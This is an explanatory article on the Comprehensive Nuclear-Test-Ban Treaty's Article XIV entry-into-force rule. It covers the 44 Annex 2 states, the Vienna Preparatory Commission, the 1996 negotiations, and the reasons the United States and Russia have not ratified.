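# The Nuclear Test Ban's Entry-into-Force Rule and the Organization That Has Stayed Provisional Since 1996

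## What must happen before the test-ban treaty takes effect?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, military or civilian, everywhere. Under Article XIV, it takes effect only after all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it, and nine of them have not. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the text on 10 September 1996, and governments began to sign it on 24 September. By late 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, but it was still not in force. A Preparatory Commission in Vienna, which the signatories created in November 1996 as an interim body, has built most of a worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests and now runs it.

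The Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) reproduces the full text. Article I forbids each party to carry out a nuclear weapon test explosion or "any other nuclear explosion", and requires it to prevent such explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. Parties must also not cause, encourage or take part in anyone else's nuclear explosions. The ban includes explosions for civil purposes, such as blasting out a canal. These could be allowed only if a review conference, due ten years after the treaty takes effect, recommended an amendment by consensus. The treaty bans only explosions, so states may keep nuclear weapons and study them by methods that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

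The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, but more than three decades passed before states agreed on a treaty banning all underground tests. The 1963 negotiators had first aimed to ban all tests, but the Soviet Union and others objected to the proposed methods of checking compliance, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban tests of 150 kilotons or more, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts at ten times the size of the Hiroshima bombing. A complete ban became realistic only when the Cold War ended and testing states began to declare moratoria. The Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum in Geneva where states negotiate arms treaties, had set up a body on the subject in 1982, but a dispute over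 the body's mandate blocked progress for years, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Substantive negotiations began in January 1994.

### Signature, ratification and deposit

To join a treaty like the CTBT, a state first has a representative sign the text, which declares its support, and later ratifies it. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines ratification as the international act by which a state establishes its consent to a treaty's obligations. Before ratifying, a government usually has to win approval at home, and Article XII of the CTBT leaves that process to each state's constitution. Ratification can come long after signing. Bill Clinton was the first to sign the CTBT, and representatives of 70 other countries, including Britain, China, France and Russia, signed it the same day, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Comprehensive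 Test Ban Treaty*. Neither the United States nor China has ratified it since.

A state completes its ratification of the CTBT by depositing a formal document, the instrument of ratification, with the UN Secretary-General, who is the treaty's depositary. Only this deposit, not a vote in a national parliament, counts towards the treaty's entry into force. The Secretary-General records the date and notifies the other states. Tonga's ambassador delivered the country's instrument on 7 July 2026 at a ceremony at UN headquarters in New York.

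A treaty becomes binding on the states that have ratified it when it enters into force. Tonga agreed to the duties in Article I when it ratified the test-ban treaty, but those duties do not yet bind Tonga or any other state.

Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, reproduced by the online arbitration archive italaw, a treaty takes effect in the manner and on the date that it provides or that the negotiating states agree on. If they have settled nothing, it takes effect once all of them have consented to be bound. Negotiators can choose a condition that is easier to meet, as they did for the Convention itself, which required 35 ratifications or accessions under Article 84. A UN conference adopted the text in May 1969, but it took until 27 January 1980 to take effect, according to the opening note to the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969).

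After hard bargaining, the CTBT's negotiators chose to require ratification by every state on a named list. This is looser than the default rule, which requires the consent of all negotiating states, because a state that took part in the talks but had no reactor can stay out without delaying the treaty's entry into force. It is still far stricter than requiring a set number of ratifications, since no number of other ratifications can make up for a missing one from the list.

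### Article XIV, paragraph by paragraph

Under paragraph 1, the treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states in Annex 2 have deposited their ratifications, but no earlier than two years after it opened for signature. The earliest possible date was 24 September 1998, and the last state would have had to deposit its ratification by 28 March of that year to meet it. The two-year minimum has had no effect since. If the last of the nine missing ratifications were deposited tomorrow, the treaty would enter into force about six months later. The requirement does not lapse or loosen over time, and the article has no waiver that would let willing states bring the treaty into force without the others.

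Paragraph 2 requires the Secretary-General to convene a conference of the ratifying states if the treaty has not taken effect after three years and a majority of those states ask for one. The deadline is clumsily worded as "three years after the date of the anniversary of its opening for signature", which the ratifying states took to mean 1999, and they met that year. The conference examines how far states have met the condition in paragraph 1 and decides by consensus what measures "consistent with international law" could speed up ratification. It may urge, coordinate and persuade, but nothing in the paragraph empowers it to remove a state from the list or to declare the treaty in force without that state's ratification.

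Under paragraph 3, the process repeats at later anniversaries until entry into force, unless a conference decides otherwise. In practice, the ratifying states have met every second year. Paragraph 4 entitles all signatories to attend as observers. Under the article's wording, a state that has signed but not ratified, such as the United States, may therefore attend but has no part in the consensus.

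Under paragraph 5, once the treaty is in force, it takes effect for each new party on the 30th day after that state deposits its instrument of ratification or accession. Accession lets a state that never signed join in a single step, but Article XIII allows it only after entry into force. India, North Korea and Pakistan, which are in Annex 2 and have not signed, must therefore each sign and then ratify before the treaty can start. States cannot exempt themselves from particular provisions of the treaty's articles and annexes when they ratify, because Article XV forbids such reservations.

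### The 44 states of Annex 2

Annex 2 sets out criteria and names the states that meet them. A state is on the list if it was a member of the Conference on Disarmament on 18 June 1996, formally took part in the Conference's 1996 session, and appeared in at least one of two reactor lists from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear programmes. These were an April 1996 list of power reactors and a December 1995 list of research reactors.

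States were therefore listed because of their reactors, whether or not they had weapons. The list includes all the states now known or believed to have nuclear weapons, but also Bangladesh, Colombia and Peru, which had only research reactors. Under Article XIV, each of these three had the same power to block the treaty as the United States. The table below groups the 44 states by what they have done so far.

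| Position | Annex 2 states |
|---|---|
| Ratified (35) | Africa: Algeria, Democratic Republic of the Congo, South Africa. Americas: Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru. Asia and the Pacific: Australia, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea, Viet Nam. Europe: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
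| Signed, ratification missing (6) | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia, United States |
| Not signed (3) | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

Every element of the formula is tied to a date, so the list stays the same when circumstances change. The annex still lists the Democratic Republic of the Congo as Zaire, a name the country gave up in 1997. The United Arab Emirates is not on the list, although it started its first power reactor in 2020. A listed state that dismantled its last reactor would stay on it.

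States cannot use the treaty's own amendment procedure to change the list either. Article X makes the annexes an integral part of the treaty, so removing a name would mean amending the treaty itself. Article VII allows a party to propose amendments only "after the entry into force of this Treaty", and an amendment conference would then have to approve the proposal by a majority of all parties, with no party voting against. By that time every state in Annex 2 would have ratified, and the list would have no further use. Article VII also has a quicker route for technical changes, but the "Annex 2" it mentions there is an annex to the treaty's Protocol, a separate document on monitoring and inspection. Bringing the treaty into force without all 44 states would therefore require a method that the treaty does not provide.

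### The count in 2026

Tonga's signature and ratification brought the totals to 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026). The totals had been 187 and 178 nine months earlier, in its *14th Article XIV Conference calls for renewed action* (2025). Of the 179 ratifications, 144 come from states outside Annex 2. These add to the number of states the treaty will bind once it takes effect, but they don't bring it closer to taking effect.

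The treaty still needs ratification from nine Annex 2 states, the hold-outs, before it can take effect. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed it, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not. The treaty has 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, so the number of signatories without ratification is coincidentally also nine. These are the six hold-outs that have signed and three states outside Annex 2, whose ratification is not required for the treaty to take effect.

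The number of missing ratifications can also rise. It went from eight to nine when Russia withdrew its ratification. The September 2025 conference expressed regret at the withdrawal in its final declaration.

Seven of the nine hold-outs have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not acknowledge its own; Egypt and Iran have none. Of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain and France have ratified the CTBT, while China, Russia and the United States are among the hold-outs. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing in late 2025. Donald Trump also accused Russia and China of carrying out tests, which both deny. A test by any of these three states today would not breach Article I, because it is not yet in force.

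### The Preparatory Commission and the CTBTO

Under Article II, the "States Parties hereby establish" the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), a permanent body with its seat in Vienna. A treaty that is not in force has no States Parties, so this organization does not yet legally exist.

On 19 November 1996, the signatories adopted the *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996), which refers to the CTBTO as a "future" body. The Commission was therefore created by the signatories' decision, not by the treaty. According to the CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission*, the resolution gave the Commission standing as an international organization in its own right, with authority to conclude agreements with states and to build and provisionally operate the monitoring system. The Commission is not part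 of the United Nations.

A state automatically joins the Preparatory Commission when it signs the treaty, but the CTBTO will include only states bound by the treaty. The six hold-outs that have signed are therefore full members of the Commission and share its costs, while India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have not signed, are outside it. The three signatories outside Annex 2 that have not ratified would lose their seats when the treaty took effect, until they ratified.

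The Commission will cease to exist when the treaty enters into force. According to the CTBTO, a Technical Secretariat will replace the Provisional Technical Secretariat, and a Director-General will replace the Executive Secretary. A Conference of the States Parties will become the main decision-making organ, and a 51-member Executive Council will supervise the work. On-site inspections, which are searches of the place of a suspected test, will become available only then. So will the measures in Article V, under which the Conference can suspend a party's rights or bring a case to the attention of the United Nations.

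The negotiators expected the Commission to hand over to the CTBTO. Article II lets a party deduct what it paid to the Commission from its later dues to the CTBTO. It also requires the Conference to hold its first session within 30 days of entry into force and to consider the manuals and draft agreements that the Commission has prepared. Neither Article II nor Article XIV sets a deadline for the handover. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission* lists the Commission's duration as "Indefinite".

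Everyday usage blurs the distinction between the Preparatory Commission and the permanent organization. The Commission's website and press releases use the name CTBTO and call its head, Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO. UNODA describes the Commission's objective in almost the same words that Article II uses for the permanent organization. When journalists report that the CTBTO has detected an explosion or opened a station, they are referring to the Preparatory Commission.

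## Why did the negotiators choose a rule that any of 44 states could block?

The Conference on Disarmament negotiated the test-ban treaty from January 1994 to August 1996, and for most of that time its members paid little attention to the entry-into-force clause, which became Article XIV. They expected to settle it easily at the end, as they had with the equivalent clause in the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. But it became the most contentious issue of the final weeks, and they ended up with a rule that most of them had not wanted.

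Much of the record of this bargaining comes from Rebecca Johnson, who reported on the talks from Geneva for a group of British non-governmental organizations. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009) draws on her notes from the time and on interviews with the Dutch chairman and the American, British, Chinese and Russian ambassadors. She had campaigned for a test ban at Greenpeace and regards the rule as a mistake, so her account of the states that insisted on it is a critic's.

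### The rival formulas

The treaty would restrict the military plans of only eight states, according to Johnson's April 1996 ACRONYM report, *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*. These were the five nuclear-weapon states plus India, Israel and Pakistan, which diplomats called the threshold states because they could make nuclear weapons but had not declared any. Almost every other country had already renounced nuclear weapons by treaty or had no nuclear industry. Negotiators disagreed about whether all eight should have to ratify the treaty before it took effect, and about how to write that condition without naming them.

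By early 1995 the working draft contained a dozen versions of the clause, as ACRONYM reported later that year. The main ones, with those that states added up to August 1996, were these:

| Condition for entry into force | Backers |
|---|---|
| A set number of ratifications, from any states | Australia and Indonesia (60), Japan (30), India from August 1996 (65) |
| A set number that includes the five nuclear-weapon states | Sweden (40), United States |
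| All members of the Conference on Disarmament | United Kingdom, France and Austria in the early stages |
| All 68 states that the IAEA listed as having, or having had, nuclear facilities | Russia, later joined by the United Kingdom, France and China |
| The five nuclear-weapon states and the three threshold states | Pakistan, after an informal British suggestion |
| A list, with a way to start without some of its members | United States, Australia, Iran |
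| A prior commitment by all parties to eliminate nuclear weapons within ten years | India, from January 1996 |

Australia argued that if the treaty required only a set number of ratifications, no single state's politics could hold it up. Japan reasoned that 30 early members could press the others to join. The obvious model was the Chemical Weapons Convention, which required 65 ratifications and named no states. Sir Michael Weston, the British ambassador, replied that such a formula offered "no guarantee of adherence by all—or indeed any" of the countries that mattered most. Britain first proposed to require ratification by every member of the Conference. Weston said that because the Conference decides by consensus, it was reasonable to expect every member to ratify what it had agreed to.

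In practice the lists were a way to include the eight states without naming them. On 4 March 1996 the British delegation targeted them openly by suggesting a formula that covered only the eight, the states on the IAEA list that no treaty barred from making nuclear weapons. Britain never formally proposed the idea, but Pakistan put it into the working draft.

Almost everyone objected to a list of eight states, made up of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states and the three threshold states. Japan and South Africa feared that it would give the threshold states a recognized status and so weaken the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognizes only five nuclear-weapon states. Egypt and other Arab states would accept nothing that seemed to legitimize Israel's arsenal. Israel was willing to appear on a list of more than 40 states but not on a list of eight, because the shorter list would have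 undercut its policy of neither confirming nor denying that it had nuclear weapons. India and China called the formula discriminatory. Some of the nuclear-weapon states also disliked being grouped with the threshold states.

### The American waiver and its variants

The United States considered ratification by the five nuclear-weapon states the minimum requirement and worried that a long list of required states would let too many others block the treaty. It proposed letting the treaty enter into force once a high share of the listed states, such as 95 per cent, had ratified, or letting a "waiver conference" dispense with the missing ratifications.

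According to *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2019), by John Carlson, a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, the treaty would have required ratification by all states with nuclear reactors. Once the five nuclear-weapon states had ratified, a majority of the ratifying states could have convened a conference to decide whether to waive the requirement for the listed states that had not yet ratified. Johnson adds that the conference could have met only if the treaty was still not in force two years after it opened for signature. If the participants agreed to the waiver, they could have set up the permanent organization and its verification system as though the treaty had taken effect. She is unsure whether all participants would have decided this or only those that had ratified.

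American delegates also saw the conference as a way to pressure states that stayed out, since those states would risk losing influence and posts in the new organization.

Many delegations liked the idea of a conference, but few accepted the American condition that all five nuclear-weapon states must ratify first. Mexico called it "multi-hostage taking", because any of the five could prevent the conference from meeting by not ratifying. Under that condition the conference still could not have met, since neither the United States nor China has ratified. China objected that the condition discriminated against the five. Some negotiators suspected that China wanted to go on testing until the treaty was fully in force, since its ambassador, Sha Zukang, had said that China would stop testing once the treaty took effect. But China announced a moratorium from 30 July 1996, the day after its last test.

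Other states tried to keep the waiver without the American condition. In February 1996 Australia proposed a list of 75 states, the Conference's members and observers, and a conference of ratifying states two years after signature. As ACRONYM pointed out, the Australian text allowed only one conference. If one of the eight was missing when it met, ratifying states that preferred to wait would have no second chance to decide. Iran proposed that the treaty should start when 65 of the 68 states on the IAEA list had ratified, so the three absentees could have been nuclear powers.

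Australia had also suggested letting each ratifying state waive the requirements for itself, as the 1967 treaty on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Latin America did. Delegations answered that this would not suit a treaty whose shared monitoring system needed enough members to start it together. Austria wanted the states that had ratified to be able to decide, by majority, to apply the treaty provisionally. The United States opposed this because provisional application would lack full legal force, so members could not compel a suspected violator to accept an inspection.

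### The case for waiting for everyone

Britain, Russia, China, Egypt and Pakistan wanted a strict rule with no waiver, for different reasons. Pakistan's was the most persuasive. Under the Australian waiver, Pakistan might ratify and then find that a majority had voted to start the treaty without India. It would then have to withdraw or give up testing while its rival stayed free to test. Under the strict rule, Pakistan could ratify first at little risk, because the treaty's ban would bind it only from the day it bound India. China had a similar worry about India. Stephen Ledogar, the American ambassador, said in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST) that neither India nor Pakistan would sign before the other. He also thought China would not deposit its ratification unless India was about to do the same.

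Britain saw the treaty mainly as a way to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, so it thought the treaty would achieve little without the threshold states. Ledogar also recalled Britain, Russia and a couple of others arguing that if the treaty could take effect without a few listed states, governments would put pressure on everyone else to let it take effect, and none on the states holding it up. British officials reportedly expected the strict rule to reassure Pakistan enough to sign, leaving India as the only threshold state outside. They thought India would hate to be alone and would eventually join.

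A list based on reactors also let the negotiators avoid naming the eight. Countries such as Canada and Australia could have built nuclear weapons decades earlier but chose not to. Ledogar said that to them, a clause singling out India, Israel and Pakistan as essential would look like a reward for staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the reactor list gave dozens of states with nothing to test the same power to block the treaty. American officials worried that one of them might use it to demand an unrelated concession, such as recognition of its claim to islands in the South China Sea.

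The British argument about pressure works only if a state minds being blamed for the delay, and India's press and parties were by then largely hostile to the treaty. There was also a less drastic way to meet Pakistan's concern. Several delegations suggested that a state could ratify on the condition that the treaty would not bind it until a named rival had ratified too. This would have protected Pakistan without giving India a veto over everyone else, but none of them formally proposed it.

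The other motives are harder to establish. Egypt wanted to bind Israel. Johnson thinks that China wanted to keep India from becoming a serious military rival or gaining equal status, and that Russia mainly wanted to be sure that China would be bound. She records speculation that Britain was getting back at the United States for testing moratoria that had closed the Nevada site Britain used while it was still refining a warhead. One senior European diplomat called Article XIV "Britain's Revenge". The evidence for this motive is thin: the British defence ministry held to the strict rule more firmly than the foreign ministry did.

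In the final weeks of the talks, Johnson (1996), in *The CTBT and the 1997 NPT PrepCom*, reported that Russia and Britain had made the entry-into-force rule a "treaty-breaker". Thirteen years later she concluded that neither they nor China would have rejected the treaty over a slightly less rigid clause. Sha never called the rule treaty-breaking, though he used such language about other disputes on which China later gave way. A former US official also recalled a Russian memo proposing that, if the Conference failed, the five nuclear-weapon states should conclude the treaty among themselves and then open it to others. If the memo was real, Russia was willing to start without the threshold states, but the only evidence is one person's recollection, and few if any of the negotiators in Geneva knew of it at the time.

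### Ramaker's drafts

The chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, therefore had to guess which threats were serious. He issued a complete draft on 28 May 1996. Its entry-into-force clause required ratification by the 37 states that would host the International Monitoring System's primary seismic stations or its radionuclide laboratories, which analyse radioactive samples. The list came from either Britain or Canada, and nobody had formally proposed it. According to senior Dutch officials, China and Russia had told Ramaker that they would not work from any draft without a strict clause covering all eight states. He later said he meant the list as a placeholder and chose it partly because no delegation had a stake in it.

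The clause began as a placeholder, but Russia's ambassador, Grigori Berdennikov, soon declared that he was satisfied with it and regarded it as final, and China and Pakistan endorsed it. Scientists who had designed the monitoring system had warned against tying the system to the dispute, and India proved them right on 26 June by withdrawing its stations from the network.

George Perkovich, an American analyst of South Asia's nuclear politics, warned in a memo he circulated in early June that making the treaty depend on India would turn it into a "hot-button political issue" there. He thought negotiators should leave India room to sign later, perhaps with inducements, and that requiring India to join was "self defeating" if it was unlikely to do so. ACRONYM had cautioned in April that too strict a condition could make the treaty "a dead letter". Non-governmental organizations began writing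 to governments, but only after ignoring the issue for two years.

On 20 June Ramaker proposed a compromise that kept the list of 37 for the first five years. After that, the treaty would enter into force automatically if at least 75 states had ratified it, unless one of them asked for a conference, which could bring it into force by a two-thirds majority. A ratifying state that disagreed could postpone its own obligations until the original condition was met, which addressed Pakistan's worry about India. India, Israel, Japan and the United States showed interest, but Britain, China, Pakistan and Russia rejected the proposal. In Johnson's view it was ingenious but complicated, and it came too late. It also relied on the list that had already angered India.

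The last real attempt to discuss the rule failed on the evening of 26 June. Weston reportedly told the Indian ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, that India was "wriggling on the end of a hook", and she answered that India was no longer a colony. The chair, Antonio de Icaza of Mexico, then asked each delegation whether it could accept the clause in the May draft. Most took him to be asking whether they had instructions to oppose it. Only India said no, although several others said they would have preferred something more flexible.

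The United States had been using the clause as a bargaining chip in its dispute with China and Russia over on-site inspections. Its leaders became involved only at the end of June, when Bill Clinton raised the matter with the British prime minister, John Major, at a summit in Lyon. Weston received a telephone call telling him to be more flexible, but by then it was too late to change the outcome.

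Ramaker presented a revised text on 28 June and announced that the negotiations were over. It replaced the monitoring-station criterion with the membership-and-reactor formula now in Annex 2. The Conference had grown from 38 to 61 members on 17 June, the day before the formula's cut-off date. Limiting the list to states that took part in the Conference's work left out Yugoslavia, which the Conference had barred during the Yugoslav wars. It also left out Iraq, because the United States did not want Saddam Hussein to have the power to block the treaty.

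Instead of a waiver, the text provided for a conference of ratifying states after three years, an idea adapted from a Canadian proposal. India feared that the "measures" this conference could take might include sanctions, but Ramaker stated on the record that they did not.

Ramaker himself was unhappy with the clause. The Clinton administration also had misgivings, but decided in early July that reopening the text could cause the whole treaty to collapse. It persuaded Britain, France, Indonesia, Russia and others to declare publicly that they regarded the text as final.

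### India's objection and the vote in New York

India wanted the nuclear-weapon states to commit to disarming by a set date, and it objected to a clause that made the treaty's entry into force depend on India's ratification. On 20 June Ghose told the Conference that India could not subscribe to the draft in its present form, nor accept any wording that affected its sovereign right to decide whether to join. By August she was arguing that it was unprecedented for a treaty to deny a sovereign country its "right of voluntary consent", according to the UN Information Service's *Many Countries, Despite Concerns, Could Accept Draft Test-Ban Treaty, Disarmament Conference Told* (1996). She said that a few countries had shaped the clause to impose obligations on India.

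This was legally wrong. The committee's report recorded that Article XIV placed no binding obligation on a state outside the treaty, and India, which has never signed, has no duties under it today. Politically, it was closer to the truth, since the British plan was to isolate India until it joined.

India would probably have stayed out under any clause that Britain, China and Russia accepted. The nuclear-weapon states were never going to accept its demand for a disarmament timetable, and Indian politics had also turned against the treaty. The Bharatiya Janata Party, which favoured nuclear weapons, became the largest party in May 1996, and its prime minister reportedly authorized nuclear tests during his 12 days in office. But India could refuse to sign without preventing others from adopting the text. ACRONYM's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) interprets Ghose's June speech as an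 offer not to block consensus if the clause did not bind India. On 8 August she proposed a simple threshold of 65 ratifications and said that India would veto the treaty if the clause still included India.

By this time the United States had reopened the supposedly final text for China. The two countries agreed that an on-site inspection would need the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council, and Ramaker included this in his last version on 14 August. Indian officials were furious that China had won a change while nobody would discuss the changes India wanted. India then blocked consensus on the treaty, and on 22 August, with Iran's support, it stopped the Conference from sending the General Assembly even a report that left out the treaty text.

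The treaty's supporters needed a way to advance it without consensus. Near the end of the 22 August session, during a speech of thanks, the Belgian ambassador asked for the text to be issued as an official Conference document in Belgium's name. The president recorded the decision before anyone objected. A few hours later Australia asked the General Assembly to take up the treaty and attached the Belgian document to its resolution. The Assembly decides by vote, so India could not block the treaty there. Some non-aligned states complained that the manoeuvre undermined the Conference's consensus rule, but they still took part in the debate.

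Australia's resolution had 127 co-sponsors, more than two-thirds of the UN's members, which discouraged India and Iran from trying to amend the text. On 10 September 1996 the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3. Bhutan, India and Libya voted against, and Cuba, Lebanon, Mauritius, Syria and Tanzania abstained. Ghose said that India would never sign, "not now, nor later", and that the treaty would never enter into force with Article XIV in place. Pakistan voted in favour but said it would not sign until its regional situation allowed, which other delegations understood to mean until India signed. The British theory that Pakistan would join and leave India isolated had failed before the treaty opened for signature.

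### Whether anyone expected a long delay

Most negotiators planned for a wait of a few years. They expected the Preparatory Commission to need at least two years to prepare the verification system, at a cost of about $74.5 million by one estimate. Article XIV fit this expectation, setting a two-year minimum before entry into force and a first conference after three years. Johnson wrote in June 1996 that most members thought even Ramaker's five-year fallback was too slow.

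In 1996, several people foresaw an indefinite delay, though Carlson may be right that "no-one foresaw" the specific figure of more than 22 years. De Icaza spoke of "excessive delay", and Johnson reported that other states feared an indefinite one. Ghose said in July that any country insisting on India's ratification "did not want the Treaty to enter into force". In the Assembly debate, one speaker said the clause "virtually guaranteed indefinite hibernation".

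The text went through anyway because governments feared that further bargaining would lose the treaty. The Assembly had asked for a finished text in time for its autumn session, and an American law called for a test ban by 30 September 1996. In late June some 20 delegations had committed in writing to finishing by the 28th, which left Ramaker even less time to find a better clause. Richard Starr, Australia's ambassador in Geneva, admitted that many delegations, including his own, were unhappy with the clause, but he called the result "a workable treaty".

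## Why have nine of the 44 states not ratified?

Britain defended the strict rule by predicting that governments would put pressure on any state that held up the treaty. Pressure has not persuaded the nine hold-outs to ratify. Some want another state to act first, and others object to the treaty itself or to the politics around it. The American position matters most, because Russia says it is matching the United States, and outside analysts think China is waiting for the United States to ratify.

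### The United States

An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, so 34 of the 100 senators can block one. Bill Clinton sent the CTBT to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings until Clinton also submitted the Kyoto climate agreement and changes to a missile-defence treaty. The White House then turned its attention to NATO enlargement, Clinton's impeachment and the air war against Yugoslavia, according to *Learning From the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Kimball, 2009). Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, which campaigned for the treaty.

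In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators wrote to demand hearings on the treaty. Republican opponents led by Jon Kyl were quietly lobbying against it, and Kyl later said they had the 34 votes needed to block it by 14 September. The Democrats apparently did not know this. When they prepared a resolution calling for a vote by the following March, the majority leader, Trent Lott, offered them a vote within days. They accepted on 1 October, partly because they expected no other chance before 2001. Clinton began lobbying in earnest only that week. On 12 October, 62 senators asked for a postponement, but a few opponents refused the unanimous consent it required.

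On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with one Democrat voting "present". Only four Republicans supported it, according to the USIS Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999). Daniel Cohen wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative that it was the first major security treaty to fail in the Senate since the Treaty of Versailles.

The opponents worried mainly about the reliability of American warheads. Six former defence secretaries, including Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, wrote that confidence in the arsenal would "inevitably decline" under a test ban. Kyl quoted their letter in the debate and cited evidence that about a third of the warhead designs fielded since 1958 had needed explosive tests to resolve problems that arose after deployment. In three-quarters of those cases, the laboratories had found the problem only because they were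 still testing (Congressional Record, 1999). Under its Stockpile Stewardship programme, the government planned to replace tests with computer simulations and laboratory experiments, but it did not expect to have all the necessary capabilities until 2010.

Richard Lugar, a Republican who had managed several arms control treaties in the Senate, also doubted that the ban would work. In *Lugar Opposes Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, Lugar (1999) said that the United States could not detect explosions below a few kilotons, and that a country could muffle a test in a suitable cavern. An on-site inspection would need 30 votes on the Executive Council, and the inspected state could put 50 square kilometres off limits. If inspectors found a violation, any permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto the punishment.

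Clinton (1999) argued that the United States had already stopped testing, and that rejecting the treaty would give other countries "a green light" to test while the United States held back. The directors of the American weapons laboratories and four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff backed the treaty. So did 32 Nobel laureates in physics, according to the Arms Control Association.

Kimball blames the treaty's defeat mainly on partisanship, a hurried debate and the White House's neglect. Lugar's statement partly supports this. He complained that the process was abrupt and that presidential leadership had been almost entirely absent, but he also had detailed objections to the treaty and said he would vote against it because of them. A longer debate might have won over some undecided senators, but it probably would not have produced the 19 extra votes the treaty needed.

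The vote did not end the American moratorium on testing, which dates from 1992. Two days later, International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999) noted that Senate opponents of the treaty still supported the moratorium. The United States could therefore keep benefiting from other countries' restraint without giving up its right to test, so senators had little reason to return to the treaty.

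Some of the technical objections have weakened since the 1999 vote. In 2002 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that the United States could keep its warheads safe and reliable without explosive tests if it funded the work properly. Kyl had cited an estimate in 1999 that the plutonium cores of some warheads would last 35 years, but in 2006 the weapons laboratories put the minimum life of most cores at 85 years. George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's former secretary of state, said in 2009 that Republicans might have been right to vote against the treaty in 1999 but would be right to vote for it now.

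Barack Obama promised in April 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively". A year later, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, his administration gave priority to a new nuclear arms agreement with Russia, and it never brought the CTBT to a vote. Many opponents had not changed their minds. Spring (2011), in *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, argued that the problems senators identified in 1999 remained and had, if anything, worsened. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025) describes a partisan split since 1999, in which Democratic administrations have supported ratification and Republican ones have not.

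In February 2018 the first Trump administration announced that it would not seek the Senate's approval. In its review of nuclear policy, it also pledged continued support for the Preparatory Commission and the monitoring system, and ruled out explosive tests unless they became necessary for the safety and effectiveness of the arsenal. According to the *Washington Post*, officials nevertheless discussed a "rapid test" in May 2020 as a way to pressure Russia and China, but they did not carry one out.

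On 30 October 2025, hours before he was due to meet the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, Donald Trump wrote that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant missile tests. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, spoke of "non-critical" tests, which produce no self-sustaining chain reaction and which the treaty allows. Trump told an interviewer that Russia and China were testing in secret and that the United States would test too.

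The next day the United States cast the only vote against the General Assembly committee's annual resolution supporting the treaty, while 174 countries voted for it and four abstained. American diplomats said their government was "not currently pursuing CTBT ratification" and so could not support calls for it.

The United States was still threatening to test in October 2026 but had not done so, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). A simple underground explosion would take at least 18 months to prepare, and one that yielded useful data could take three years or more. Brandon Williams, who runs the agency responsible for US warheads, told senators at a 2025 confirmation hearing that he would not advise testing.

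### Russia

Russia ratified in 2000, the year after the US Senate rejected the treaty. As late as 2017, its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, co-wrote an essay, "Time to Finish What We Started", with the head of the Preparatory Commission. In October 2023 the Duma, the lower house of parliament, voted to withdraw the ratification. Vladimir Putin completed the withdrawal in November, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2025).

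Russian officials said that the United States had failed to ratify for more than two decades and that Russia was restoring "strategic parity", according to the European Leadership Network's *Tried and tested* (2025). They also said that Russia would resume testing if the United States did, in effect promising not to go first. Russia remains a signatory and has kept its domestic laws on carrying out the treaty, according to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*. The authorities have since repeated their explanation, blaming the treaty's failure to enter into force on American unwillingness to accept international limits in *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant marking the treaty's thirtieth anniversary.

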